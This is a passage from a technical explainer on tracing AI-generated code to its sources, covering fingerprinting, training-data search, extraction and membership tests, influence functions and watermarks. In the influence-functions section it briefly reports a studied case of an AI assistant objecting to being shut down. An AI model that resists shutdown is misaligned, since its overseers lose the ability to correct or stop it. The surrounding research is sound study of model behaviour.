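A larger window makes the index smaller but raises the guaranteed length. If the hashes are random, winnowing keeps a proportion of about

$$d = \frac{2}{w+1}.$$

Two neighbouring windows of w hashes cover w + 1 hashes between them. The second window adds a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these hashes is first or last, because otherwise both windows contain it and keep it. The chance of a new fingerprint is therefore 2 in w + 1, so a window of 4 keeps about 40% of the hashes and a window of 100 keeps about 2%.

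An older method keeps every hash that is divisible by a fixed number. It doesn't guarantee that a shared run of any length will be found. With an index of the same size and a large window, it would miss a given run of the length guaranteed by the newer method about 13.5% of the time. When Schleimer and colleagues tried the older method on 500,000 web pages, one stretch of more than 29,900 characters had no fingerprint.

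Matches shorter than k are ignored. From their experience running MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues report that each kind of document has a value of k at which matches are probably copying, while a slightly smaller k produces many obvious false positives. They also found that replacing all variable names with one constant and raising k by 1 worked as well as a more elaborate method of matching renamed variables. These were informal observations, mostly on student assignments. A value of k that suits a class of students may be too small for a collection of billions of files, which contains far more code that could match by chance.

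### Exact search in training data

The search engine infini-gram keeps the full text, whereas fingerprints discard most of it. Infini-gram finds exact matches using a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same beginning in a dictionary. A computer can find them by repeatedly halving the section of the list it searches, which takes a little over 40 steps for 4.6 trillion positions.

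*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to match a model's answers against its full training data, about 3.2 billion documents for OLMo-2-32B-Instruct. For each position in the answer, the program looks up the text from there to the end. That full text is rarely in the training data, but the search finds where it would belong in the alphabetical list. The longest match must begin at one of the two neighbouring entries, so one search per position is enough. Matching an answer of 458 tokens, the average length in the test, took about 4.5 seconds.

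OLMoTrace then keeps the matches made of the rarest words, at most one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or up to 20 matches for a 400-token function. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each match and ranks the documents by how relevant their wording is to the prompt and answer.

Two design choices make OLMoTrace less suitable for code. A match can't continue past the end of a line, so an exact 40-line copy appears as at least 40 separate matches. It also can't continue past a full stop, and expressions such as `row.price` contain one. OLMoTrace imposes these rules, but the index doesn't, so someone with the same index could search for whole functions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed alternative that indexes raw characters instead of tokens, which allows more flexible searches.

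Renaming is a more basic problem for exact search, because each new name ends the match. Gurioli and colleagues tested OLMoTrace on renamed code fragments in a collection of 100,000 snippets. Their measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives each search 1 if the true source comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, or 0 if it is missing, then averages the scores. OLMoTrace scored 44.3% for 60-token fragments and only 67.3% for 480-token ones. The true source was always in the collection, but the short pieces between renamed words also occurred in many other files.

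### Comparing structure and meaning

A parser, the part of a compiler that works out a program's grammar, represents code as a syntax tree. In the example function, the loop is a branch of the tree, and the addition and multiplication are smaller branches of it. A tool that compares trees without looking at names treats the type 2 clone as identical to the original. It can also recognise most of the type 3 clone, since the new "if" statement adds a branch and leaves the multiplication intact. The code has to be complete enough to parse, and a fragment from the middle of a function may not be.

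Data-flow comparison instead follows values through the program. In all five versions of the function, the result depends on each item's price and count and on the tax rate. A tool that records these dependencies can ignore the order of unrelated statements, and it might even link the type 4 clone to the original if it treats `sum` as repeated addition. This analysis is slower, and many independently written functions have the same data flow. Both techniques are therefore better for checking a short list of candidates than for searching billions of files.

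Embedding search is fast enough to produce that list. A neural network turns each piece of code into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training teaches it to give related pieces similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Because the network summarises the whole passage, a few edits don't break the match. It may also give high scores to two functions that merely do similar things.

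| Method | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact search | Yes, after removing layout and comments | Only the pieces between changed names | Only unedited stretches | No |
| Winnowing with names replaced | Yes | Yes | Unedited stretches above the guaranteed length | No |
| Syntax trees | Yes | Yes | Often | Rarely |
| Data flow | Yes | Yes | Often | Sometimes |
| Embedding search | Yes | Yes | Often | Sometimes, with many false alarms |

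### Combining embeddings with fingerprints

Gurioli and colleagues' HybridSourceTracker finds candidates with embedding search and ranks them with winnowing. Its network, SourceTracker, has 300 million weights and represents each snippet as a vector of 1,024 numbers. A database retrieves the 100 snippets whose vectors are most similar to the query's, and winnowing with k = 5 and w = 4 reorders them by how much their fingerprints overlap with the query's. The ranking step takes about 0.3 milliseconds. Search time grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size, so the researchers estimate that searching billions of snippets would take less than a second. In their implementation, the time to search with winnowing alone grew roughly in proportion to the collection's size.

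The training and testing data consisted of 10 million snippets from The Stack v2, though the searches covered at most 100,000 snippets. Each query was a fragment of one snippet. For half the queries, a program first replaced some recurring words with random strings to imitate renaming. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank in the largest collection.

| Fragment length | Average lines | Embedding search alone | Winnowing alone | HybridSourceTracker |
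|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 5.5% | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 2.2 | 21.9% | 46.0% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 53.8% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 81.2% | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 90.5% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 98.8% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

For fragments of one or two lines, the hybrid is worse than winnowing because the embedding search often leaves the source out of its 100 candidates. The two perform equally well at 30 tokens, and the hybrid is 5.4 percentage points better at 60. Its advantage shrinks for longer fragments, which every method finds easily. At this scale, the hybrid's main benefit is therefore speed, and it improves accuracy only modestly.

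The simulated renaming was mild. The program replaced only words of more than three characters that occurred more than twice, each with a probability of 20%. Raising the probability to 60% lowered the hybrid's average score from 71.8% to 68.6%, so heavier renaming of these words has a limited effect.

Real generated code is harder to trace for two reasons. A model may edit statements as well as names, and Gurioli and colleagues left out type 3 and 4 clones because such code may not have a single identifiable source. Every query in the test also had a source in the collection, so the scores measure how well the system finds a source that exists, not how often it would present a plausible but wrong source for original code.

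To get some idea of that second problem, the researchers asked a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly a fragment derived from a retrieved snippet. For 480-token fragments, true sources averaged 4.91 and wrong results averaged 2.63. Ratings for the wrong results varied widely, and some of those results may be near-copies of the true source. Three models gave the same rating in only 44% of cases.

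The fingerprint score also depends on how much code the tool compares at once. HybridSourceTracker uses Jaccard similarity, the number of fingerprints two pieces of code share divided by the number of distinct fingerprints across both. If a function has 100 fingerprints and 90 of them occur in a file with 1,000, the Jaccard similarity is 90 / (100 + 1,000 − 90), or about 9%. The function's containment, the share of its fingerprints found in the file, is 90%. Containment is the better guide when a function may come from a large file.

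### Searching the web for a match

When the training data is secret, a tool can look for similar code on the web. CodeGenLink (Bifolco, Annicchiarico et al., 2025), an extension for GitHub Copilot, uses a language model with web search to find pages related to a piece of generated code. It then extracts the code from each page and discards pages whose code isn't similar enough. The user can choose to measure similarity with a clone detector, a comparison of the words in both pieces, or both. For the remaining pages, the tool looks for a licence in the repository's metadata, in a licence file or on the page.

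Most of the links a language model supplies are poor, so the filtering is essential. For 201 programming tasks in Java and Python, the search returned 541 links, and the researchers judged 43 (8%) of them highly relevant. When the clone detector required a similarity of at least 0.5, about 90% of the links that passed were correct, and at 0.8 all of them were. Word comparison was less precise. On one of the two sets of tasks, 58% of the links that passed were correct at a threshold of 0.5 and 81% at 0.8.

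These figures measure precision, the share of reported links that are right. Bifolco and colleagues couldn't measure recall, the share of true sources that the tool finds, because nobody knows the true source of most generated code. A high threshold may therefore produce perfect precision while missing most sources. They had also picked about half of the tasks because earlier work had found a relevant link for them.

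CodeGenLink found a licence for 240 of the 541 links, and 223 of these were correct. Some of the errors came from web pages whose licence covered the page's text but not its code. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials with no clear licence. The tool also can't determine which came first, the code on the web or the assistant's version.

### Checks built into coding tools

A check that runs while a programmer types has much less time than any of these searches. GitHub gives the matching system behind Copilot 10 to 20 milliseconds to search billions of files. The system compares a suggestion and its surrounding code, about 150 characters or around four lines, with an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. If the user or their organisation blocks matches, Copilot hides any suggestion that is "a match, or a near match", according to GitHub's documentation. If they allow matches,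 Copilot shows the suggestion and records the address and licence of the matching files.

Copilot doesn't search private repositories or code hosted outside GitHub, and GitHub refreshes the index only every few months. In the editor, Copilot logs a match only when the programmer accepts the suggestion unchanged. GitHub says that fewer than 1% of suggestions typically match public code. Its 2021 estimate of one recitation in 11,000 suggestions is consistent with that figure, since it left out conventional code.

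The most important gap is in agents, which write and edit whole files on their own. Copilot's cloud agent doesn't support blocking. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) announced that the agent would instead highlight matches in its session logs, even for customers who had chosen to block them. GitHub's *Application card* adds that the command-line version may also produce matching code despite that setting. The app-building tool Spark may do so too, and it gives no references to the original. A firm that turned on blocking when Copilot only completed lines may wrongly assume that the setting still covers everything Copilot writes.

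A match in the log doesn't always identify the source. In one of GitHub's sample entries, a solution to the beginner's exercise FizzBuzz matches two repositories, one under GPL-3.0 and one with no licence that GitHub could identify. Thousands of people have written this program, so neither repository is likely to be the origin.

Microsoft offers GitHub's matching system through Azure, its cloud service, so firms can also check code from other assistants. But Microsoft warns that the system's index is current only through April 6, 2023, so it misses even exact copies of code from projects that appeared on GitHub later.

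Amazon's tools label suggestions that are "similar to publicly available code", according to AWS's *Using code references*. Amazon Q Developer does this by default in most editors. In Microsoft's Visual Studio, for example, the log shows the licence, the original code and the part of the suggestion that resembles it. AWS will end support for Q Developer's editor plugins on April 30, 2027, and recommends its newer tool Kiro, according to *Amazon Q Developer IDE plugins end of support*. In Kiro, the log appears only if users turn references on, according to Kiro's *Code references*. A firm that moves to Kiro and keeps the default settings could therefore mistake a missing log for a sign that no matches were found.

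Separate scanners can check a finished product regardless of which tool wrote it. ScanOSS computes winnowing fingerprints for each file and compares them with a database of open-source code. It ignores spacing and punctuation but keeps variable names, so a copy with many renamed variables may share no fingerprint with the original. FOSSology mainly looks for licence texts and copyright notices. It works well for open-source packages included whole, but it finds nothing in a function copied without its notice, and functions from an AI assistant usually lack one.

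| Check | What it searches | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in the editor | Public repositories on GitHub.com | Short or heavily edited copies, very recent code, code on other sites |
| Copilot cloud agent | The same | The same, and it reports matches without blocking them |
| Azure's code check | GitHub code up to April 6, 2023 | All later code |
| Amazon Q Developer and Kiro | Open-source code | Everything, if references are off |
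| ScanOSS | A database of open-source code | Copies with many new names |
| FOSSology | Licence texts and notices in the firm's own files | Copied code without a notice |

### Setting a threshold

Every method that scores similarity needs a threshold above which it reports a match. Lowering the threshold finds more copies and raises more false alarms. When copying is rare, false alarms can outnumber real copies even if the tool seems accurate.

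Suppose a firm checks 10,000 generated passages, of which 1% are copies. Its tool finds 90% of copies and wrongly flags 2% of the other passages. It will flag 90 of the 100 copies and 198 of the 9,900 originals, so its precision is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 198} \approx 31\%.$$

More than two in three alarms are false. If only one passage in 11,000 were a copy, as in GitHub's early estimate, the same tool would raise about 200 false alarms in 10,000 passages and find, on average, less than one copy.

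Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise precision to 48% (90 of 189 alarms), whereas finding every copy at the original rate would raise it only to 34% (100 of 298). Ignoring short matches and standard text can reduce false alarms, as can checking each alarm with a second method. If the second method had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 81 copies and about 4 false alarms would remain, and precision would be 95%. But conventional code is likely to trigger false alarms in both methods, so the improvement will be smaller.

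A firm can estimate its false-alarm rate by running the tool on code that its staff wrote before they had an AI assistant. Some of the alarms may point to code that a person copied, which the firm would also want to know about.

### Finding the source of the 40-line function

In the running example, the assistant's filter might not have flagged the function, so the absence of a warning is weak evidence that the function is original. If most of the 36 matching lines contain a renamed variable, few unbroken matches of 150 characters remain, and GitHub doesn't publish how much a "near match" may differ.

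The employer should therefore search again with names replaced. Thirty-six of the function's lines are a type 2 clone, and the other four have type 3 edits. If each line has about the same number of fingerprints, the containment score will be a little under 90%, because k-grams that overlap the edited lines no longer match. Finding the source shouldn't be difficult if the collection includes it. The match is longer than the average fragment in the HybridSourceTracker test, which was 480 tokens, and the true source almost always ranked first in that test.

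The search may well return the GPL-2.0 project, copies of it, and perhaps a project under another licence that contains the same function. The employer should compare when the function first appeared in each repository. The earliest version is the best candidate for the original, though its author could have copied it from somewhere outside the collection. An MIT licence on a repository that contains a later copy doesn't remove the original author's conditions.

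The Stack v2 makes this comparison easier because its files carry permanent identifiers from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code. Gurioli and colleagues note that these identifiers lead to the repository, its history of changes and its authors. For code from elsewhere, the employer can record the matching file's address and exact version, along with the assistant's unedited output. It will need both to investigate whether the model memorized the function or produced the same code because most programmers would write it that way.

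## Showing that a match comes from the training data

The assistant could have memorized the 36 matching lines, or produced them because that is the usual way to write such a function. The lines could also have been in its prompt, for example because the programmer pasted them in or an agent downloaded the project. The source matters because copyright law allows two people to write the same thing independently.

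The employer should first check whether the original code was in the prompt. If it was, even a perfect copy is no evidence about training, though the user may still have a licence problem. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026), Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues gave an OLMo 2 assistant 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 that were not in it, and asked it to repeat them. It succeeded equally often with both. For this check, the employer needs a record of everything the assistant received, including open files and search results.

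If the original wasn't in the prompt, the available tests depend on how much access the investigator has.

| Test | Access needed | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The model's text output | The model can write the passage from a given prompt |
| Extraction probability | The probability of each token | The same, with an exact figure |
| Membership inference | Usually the probability of each token | The passage was in the training data |
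| Reference model | Output from two versions of a model | The model learned the passage from data that only one version saw |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | A training example made the output more probable |
| Corpus search | The training data | The model could have learned the passage |

A user of a commercial assistant often has only the text output, while its developer can run every test.

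### Measuring extraction probability

Extraction probability is the chance that a model writes a particular passage in response to a particular prompt. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ and a prompt $c$, it is the product of the token probabilities:

$$q = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_t \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

Someone with access to these probabilities can calculate $q$ by running the model over the passage once. Someone without them has to request many outputs and count the copies. If one sample yields the passage with probability $q$, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent samples does is

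$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a function on each independent attempt, the chance of seeing at least one copy in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An investigator would need about 300 attempts to raise that chance to 95%. Ten failed attempts are therefore very weak evidence that a model can't reproduce a function.

Greedy decoding can also miss memorized text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Llama 1 13B's greedy continuation differed slightly from the book, but the model had a 14% chance of writing the exact text when it sampled each token from the 40 most probable.

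A slightly altered copy may matter as much as an exact one, so the goal is to find the total probability that a model outputs any close variant of a passage. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token passage, too many to check one by one. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, since a reliable estimate of a 0.1% probability needs around 100,000 samples.

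The method is a form of beam search. At each step, it extends the 20 most probable partial continuations with each one's 40 most probable next tokens, then discards all but the 20 most probable results before the next step. After the last token, it has up to 800 complete continuations. It adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the original, where an edit is an insertion, a deletion or a replacement. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of generating any text that close to the original, because the search can miss some variants. For the *Gatsby* passage, the sum was 72%, five times the probability of the exact text.

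The search takes about as much compute as generating 20 samples. It works well for memorized text because a 50-token continuation can reach a probability of 0.1% only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 87%. Such a continuation consists mostly of the model's most likely tokens, which are the ones the search explores.

The researchers applied this to 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and counted those the model had at least a 0.1% probability of reproducing. The share was 2.57% when they allowed five edits and 1.42% for exact text. Greedy decoding reproduced 1.62% with edits allowed and 0.61% exactly, so the usual test of exact greedy copies missed about three-quarters of the 2.57%. The rates for 5,000 passages from after the model's training cutoff were close to zero.

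These results are for prose. In code, 50 tokens is about five lines, and five edits would cover a few renamed variables but not heavy renaming. An investigator should therefore score the project's original text as well as the assistant's version. The model would have memorized the original names, and the new ones may come from the programmer's surrounding code.

### Calibrating on text the model never saw

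A model gives a high probability to predictable text as well as to memorized text. The July 2026 paper by Cooper and colleagues therefore argues that the threshold for calling a passage memorized must come from similar text that the model has never seen.

Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after its training cutoff. Given the preceding 50 tokens, the model reproduced the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, based on the unseen passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization could be ordinary prediction. For 50-token continuations, the reproduction rate fell to 0.74% and the false-positive rate to 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data. A 10-token match, about one line of code, is therefore weak evidence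 that the code came from the training data, while an exact match of several lines is much stronger.

The same comparison can test a single passage. The investigator scores the passage and $N$ unseen controls in the same way, then calculates

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high}}{N + 1}.$$

With 99 controls, $\hat{p}$ is 1/100 if none scores as high as the passage and 5/100 if four do. A passage of the same kind that was not in the training data would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would come first among 100 1% of the time. Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

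This guarantee holds only if the controls are comparable. For books, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author, but they could not calculate a false-positive rate from a single control book. For the GPL-2.0 project, good controls would be functions of similar length and purpose that its programmers wrote after the model's training cutoff. Some apparently new functions will contain old code. If the model has memorized that code, the controls will score too high, and the test will miss more real copies but won't raise more false alarms.

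A long passage's probability can be evidence of memorization even when it is tiny, because the model gives comparable unseen text an even lower probability. For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds for counting 50-token book passages as memorized ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. A failed attempt to extract code is therefore poor evidence that a model hasn't memorized it.

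### Can a model reproduce text that was not in its training data?

One objection to all of this is that models can complete text that does not appear in their training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025). They trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the model completed exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

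The researchers searched the training data for a random sample of these passages and found near-duplicates of every one. When they instead deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a collected passage, the rate fell to about 1%. Most of what remained followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the exact-deletion experiment with a version of OLMo 2 and found that many of the passages the model could complete were licence notices and other standard text.

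Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate of a text has, for practical purposes, been trained on the text itself. This answers the objection fairly well, since the experiments give no example of a model generating a long, distinctive passage that happened to match an original outside its training data. Calibration also deals with the Roman numerals, because text of the same kind that was not in the training data would score just as high.

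But the objection does limit what an extraction test can prove. If the model assigns the 40-line function a high probability, that is evidence that the model learned it from somewhere, but not necessarily from the project that the search found.

Failing to find an exact string in the training data doesn't prove that the model learned nothing from the work, which weakens a possible defence for developers. Liu and colleagues trained models on corrupted copies of recent texts that the models could not have seen before, replacing about half of the tokens with random ones. Even a model with 0.5 billion weights then reproduced one of the original texts exactly.

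### Comparing the model with a reference model

The alternative to calibration, which compares different texts in the same model, is to compare two models on the same text. Suppose a training example consists of an opening $p$ and a continuation $x$. The example is counterfactually memorized if, under greedy decoding, a model trained on it writes $x$ when given $p$, but a model trained on the same data without it does not.

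Training a second large model for every example would cost far too much, so Meeus and colleagues mostly used earlier saved versions of the same model. They studied OLMo-3 in two sizes, StarCoder and CrystalCoder, with functions in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go. A language model selected functions of 10 to 50 lines that contained meaningful logic, such as a company's business rules. This left up to 5,000 functions in each dataset. Each prompt was a function's signature and up to 250 tokens of the code before it.

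The study measured near-verbatim copying with BLEU, which scores overlap in runs of one to four tokens, and used a threshold of 0.75. By this measure, the models counterfactually memorized 0.3% to 1.0% of the functions. The reference models made a large difference. On one set of Python functions, OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% near-verbatim and its reference model reproduced 1.2%, but only 0.5% met the counterfactual definition.

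The researchers also looked for functional memorization, in which a model reproduces what a function does but not its wording. A coding agent, Claude Code, designed 10 test inputs for each original function, set up whatever files or services it needed, and ran the original and the generated versions. It compared everything an observer could see, including returned values, error messages and changes to files. The similarity of an original $x$ and a generated function $x^*$ is the share of the $N$ valid inputs $I_k$ on which they behave identically:

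$$\mathrm{SIM}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(x, I_k) = \mathrm{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\right].$$

A function counted as functionally memorized if the model's version scored at least 0.8 on behaviour and below 0.75 on BLEU, and the reference model's version scored below 0.8 on behaviour. The rates were 1.0% to 3.4% for OLMo-3-32B, 0.7% to 2.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, and 0.3% to 0.5% for StarCoder and CrystalCoder. OLMo-3-32B's rates were highest in C and Rust (3.4%) and about half that in Java and Go.

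Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution tests flagged for OLMo-3-32B. Of the functions that text comparison did flag, 66.9% didn't behave like the original. Such functions might share standard code or a description with it but differ in an important step. A function with many renamed variables, like the employer's, could easily fall below the BLEU threshold and show up only in the execution tests.

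Running each function took two to five minutes on average, so the researchers tried using language models to judge faster whether two functions behave alike. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 68% of the matches at a false-positive rate of 1%, but as few as 37% with other prompts. A Llama model found 45% to 60%, and text comparison found 26% to 29%. Only 1.97% of the functions in this test were true matches, so even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. In 10,000 functions, Sonnet at its best would find 134 of the 197 matches and wrongly flag 98 others, a precision of about 58%.

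Comparisons with reference models can overestimate or underestimate memorization. The later version of OLMo-3 was trained on much more than the tested functions, so some apparent memorization may reflect better programming ability. The earlier version had already been trained on some of the same code, which would hide memorization. The rates also apply only to functions with meaningful logic, which made up 7% to 10% of the code the researchers sampled.

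### Membership inference

Membership inference asks whether a particular text was in the training data, whether or not the model would ever write it out. The usual approach gives the text a score and answers yes if the score exceeds a threshold. *Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (2026) assumes that the tester can query the model for token probabilities, and that code from the training data will have lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model:

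$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right).$$

Simple code has low perplexity even if the model has never seen it. Other tests try to correct for this by looking only at the least probable tokens, comparing the code with slightly edited versions of it, or subtracting a smaller model's score.

These corrections don't help much with code. In *Are AI Coders Snitches?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried nine tests on eight code models, using 9,600 functions from known training collections and newer GitHub projects. They measured the AUC, the chance that a random training function scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5. On Python functions, perplexity averaged 0.612, and seven other tests did worse. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen functions, perplexity identified only 10.6% of the training functions.

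One test, ReCaLL, which measures how much a text's probability changes when unseen code precedes it, averaged 0.796. In this experiment, the preceding code came from the same recent projects as the unseen functions and shared phrases with them. ReCaLL may therefore have detected which functions came from similar projects rather than which ones the model had seen.

The age of the code can also distort test results. When Li and colleagues replaced the unseen functions with code from 2026, the average AUC for perplexity rose from 0.578 to 0.738, although the models and the training functions stayed the same. Newer code uses newer libraries and names, so an older model assigns it a lower probability. A test can therefore look accurate because it separates old code from new, and it would then wrongly flag old code that the model never saw as training data.

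Renaming makes detection even harder. For one StarCoder2 model, replacing names in the training functions with synonyms lowered the AUC of a leading test from 0.604 to 0.539. Also changing some statements lowered it to 0.460, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

TraWiC, the method in *Trained Without My Consent* (Majdinasab, Nikanjam and Khomh, 2024), tests whether a file was in a model's training data. It needs only the model's text output, but the model must be able to fill gaps in code. TraWiC hides the file's variable, function and class names, its strings and its comments one at a time and prompts the model to restore them. Names must match exactly, while strings and comments may differ a little. A classifier then decides based on the success rate for each kind of element. The approach is sensible because names and comments vary more between programmers than syntax does.

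TraWiC correctly judged whether a file was in the training data of the model SantaCoder for 83.87% of files. It recognised 89% of the training files but also wrongly flagged 28% of the others. It did worse on whole projects, clearing only 1% to 47% of those that were not in the training data, depending on the settings.

The choice of files may also have made the task easier. SantaCoder's developers had excluded files with very few or very many comments, and these became the unseen examples. A classifier that counts restored comments could partly learn to recognise well-commented files. Majdinasab and colleagues trained Llama 2 and Mistral on the chosen files for three rounds, using the same gap-filling task as the test. A file that a commercial model saw once among billions would probably be harder to detect.

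Even a reliable test of whether a project was in the training data would help the employer only a little. A popular public project quite likely was, and its presence there doesn't establish that a particular output came from it. Its presence matters more to a rights holder whose complaint is about the training itself. An author can make that presence easier to prove by planting text in the code beforehand.

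### Influence functions

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused an output. Ideally, an investigator would remove one example, train the model again and see what changed. Influence functions estimate the effect of a much smaller change, in which one example counts very slightly more during training. The estimated influence of a training example $z$ on an output $y$ is

$$I(z, y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)^{\top} \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z).$$

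The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the weights, and the gradient on the left is the direction that makes $y$ more probable. The Hessian $H$ describes how sharply the training error curves as the weights change. Its inverse reduces the effect of changes that would make the model much worse on its other training data. If the two directions agree after this adjustment, $z$ has a positive influence on $y$.

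The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight, so a model with 52 billion weights would need a matrix of about 2.7 × 10²¹ numbers. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which replaces the full matrix with much smaller ones for separate layers, to study models of that size. The researchers still had to calculate a gradient for every candidate example, and could search only part of the training data.

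"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" found that influence on a model's output was usually spread over many training examples. In larger models, the most influential text was often related to the output by theme and not by wording. One output studied was an assistant's objection to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential passages shared short phrases with this reply but had little to do with its meaning. For a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew, and it had few words in common with the reply.

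A training example can therefore have a high influence on a function without being copied into it. A tutorial that showed how to solve a problem could have more influence than the project whose lines the function matches. Copied code can also have low influence. If the training data contains a hundred copies of a function, giving one copy slightly more weight may change very little, even though the model has memorized the text.

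The estimates are also unreliable in some settings. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) found that both EK-FAC and the alternative it proposed performed poorly on a model with 2.8 billion weights, though the test searched only 400 training examples. Repeating the EK-FAC calculation with the same settings sometimes gave different results. Checking an estimate by retraining takes a lot of compute: about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar.

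Most assistants are trained further after they learn from the main collection of text and code. Grosse and colleagues didn't cover this later stage, but *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the method to it and includes a case study on a 3-billion-parameter model whose training data is public for both stages. A developer could use such a method to find possible sources for a generated function, but would still have to compare the code.

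### Testing the 40-line function

With only the assistant's text output, the employer can start by comparing the two functions side by side. The most informative matches are in details that the task doesn't dictate, such as an arbitrary constant, an oddly worded error message or a bug. If all 36 lines follow from a published file format, coincidence is a reasonable explanation.

The employer can then give the assistant the opening of the project's function 100 times, in new sessions without access to the project or the web. The similarity filter should be off because it could hide copies. The employer should do the same with 99 comparable functions written after the model's training cutoff and score all the outputs with names replaced. If the assistant reproduces the project's function five times and none of the controls that often, $\hat{p}$ is 1/100.

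An older model whose training ended before the project appeared is a better reference model than another company's assistant, provided it can program about as well as the model being tested. If the older model also writes the 36 lines, they are probably the usual way to do the job, or they come from an older source that the search didn't find. The other company's assistant was probably trained on much of the same public code, so if it writes the same function, both models may have memorized it.

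## Marking code in advance with watermarks and planted text

The tests in the previous section work on unmarked code, but marking code in advance can make detection easier. A model developer can add an output watermark, a statistical pattern in the model's text that later shows that the model wrote it. An author can add a planted marker to published code, a distinctive string or pattern that later shows that someone trained a model on that code. Neither is enough to show that a given passage is a copy, because an output watermark doesn't show where the model learned the code and a planted marker doesn't show which outputs come from the marked project.

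### How an output watermark works

The best-known design comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023). Before the model picks each token, a program hashes the previous token and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list. It then adds a constant δ to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies that token's odds against any red one by $e^\delta$. With δ = 2, the factor is about 7.4, so if a green token and a red one were equally likely, the green one now has an 88% chance of being picked over the other.

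Anyone who knows the hash function and its key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. Unmarked text of T tokens contains γT green tokens on average. If G is the number found, the test is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}.$$

Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, γ is 0.25 and 80 tokens are green. Unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{37.5} \approx 6.1$, so z is (80 − 50)/6.1, or 4.9. Unmarked text would score this high about once in two million passages. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which gives about 3 false alarms in 100,000.

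These error rates hold only if each token's colour is independent of the others. In code it often isn't, because the same pairs of tokens recur and a given pair always gets the same colour. A human-written file that uses one green pair 50 times could trigger a false alarm. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this.

### Why code is harder to mark than prose

A watermark needs places where several tokens would do equally well. This freedom is measured as entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. After `for (i=0; i<n;` entropy is low because there is little choice about what comes next. A weak watermark leaves such tokens alone, so the code contains too few green tokens for detection. Strengthening the watermark pushes the model towards wrong tokens, and a single wrong token can break a program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2023)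 gives an example in which the correct next word, `sum`, was on the red list, so the model wrote `mean` and the code failed.

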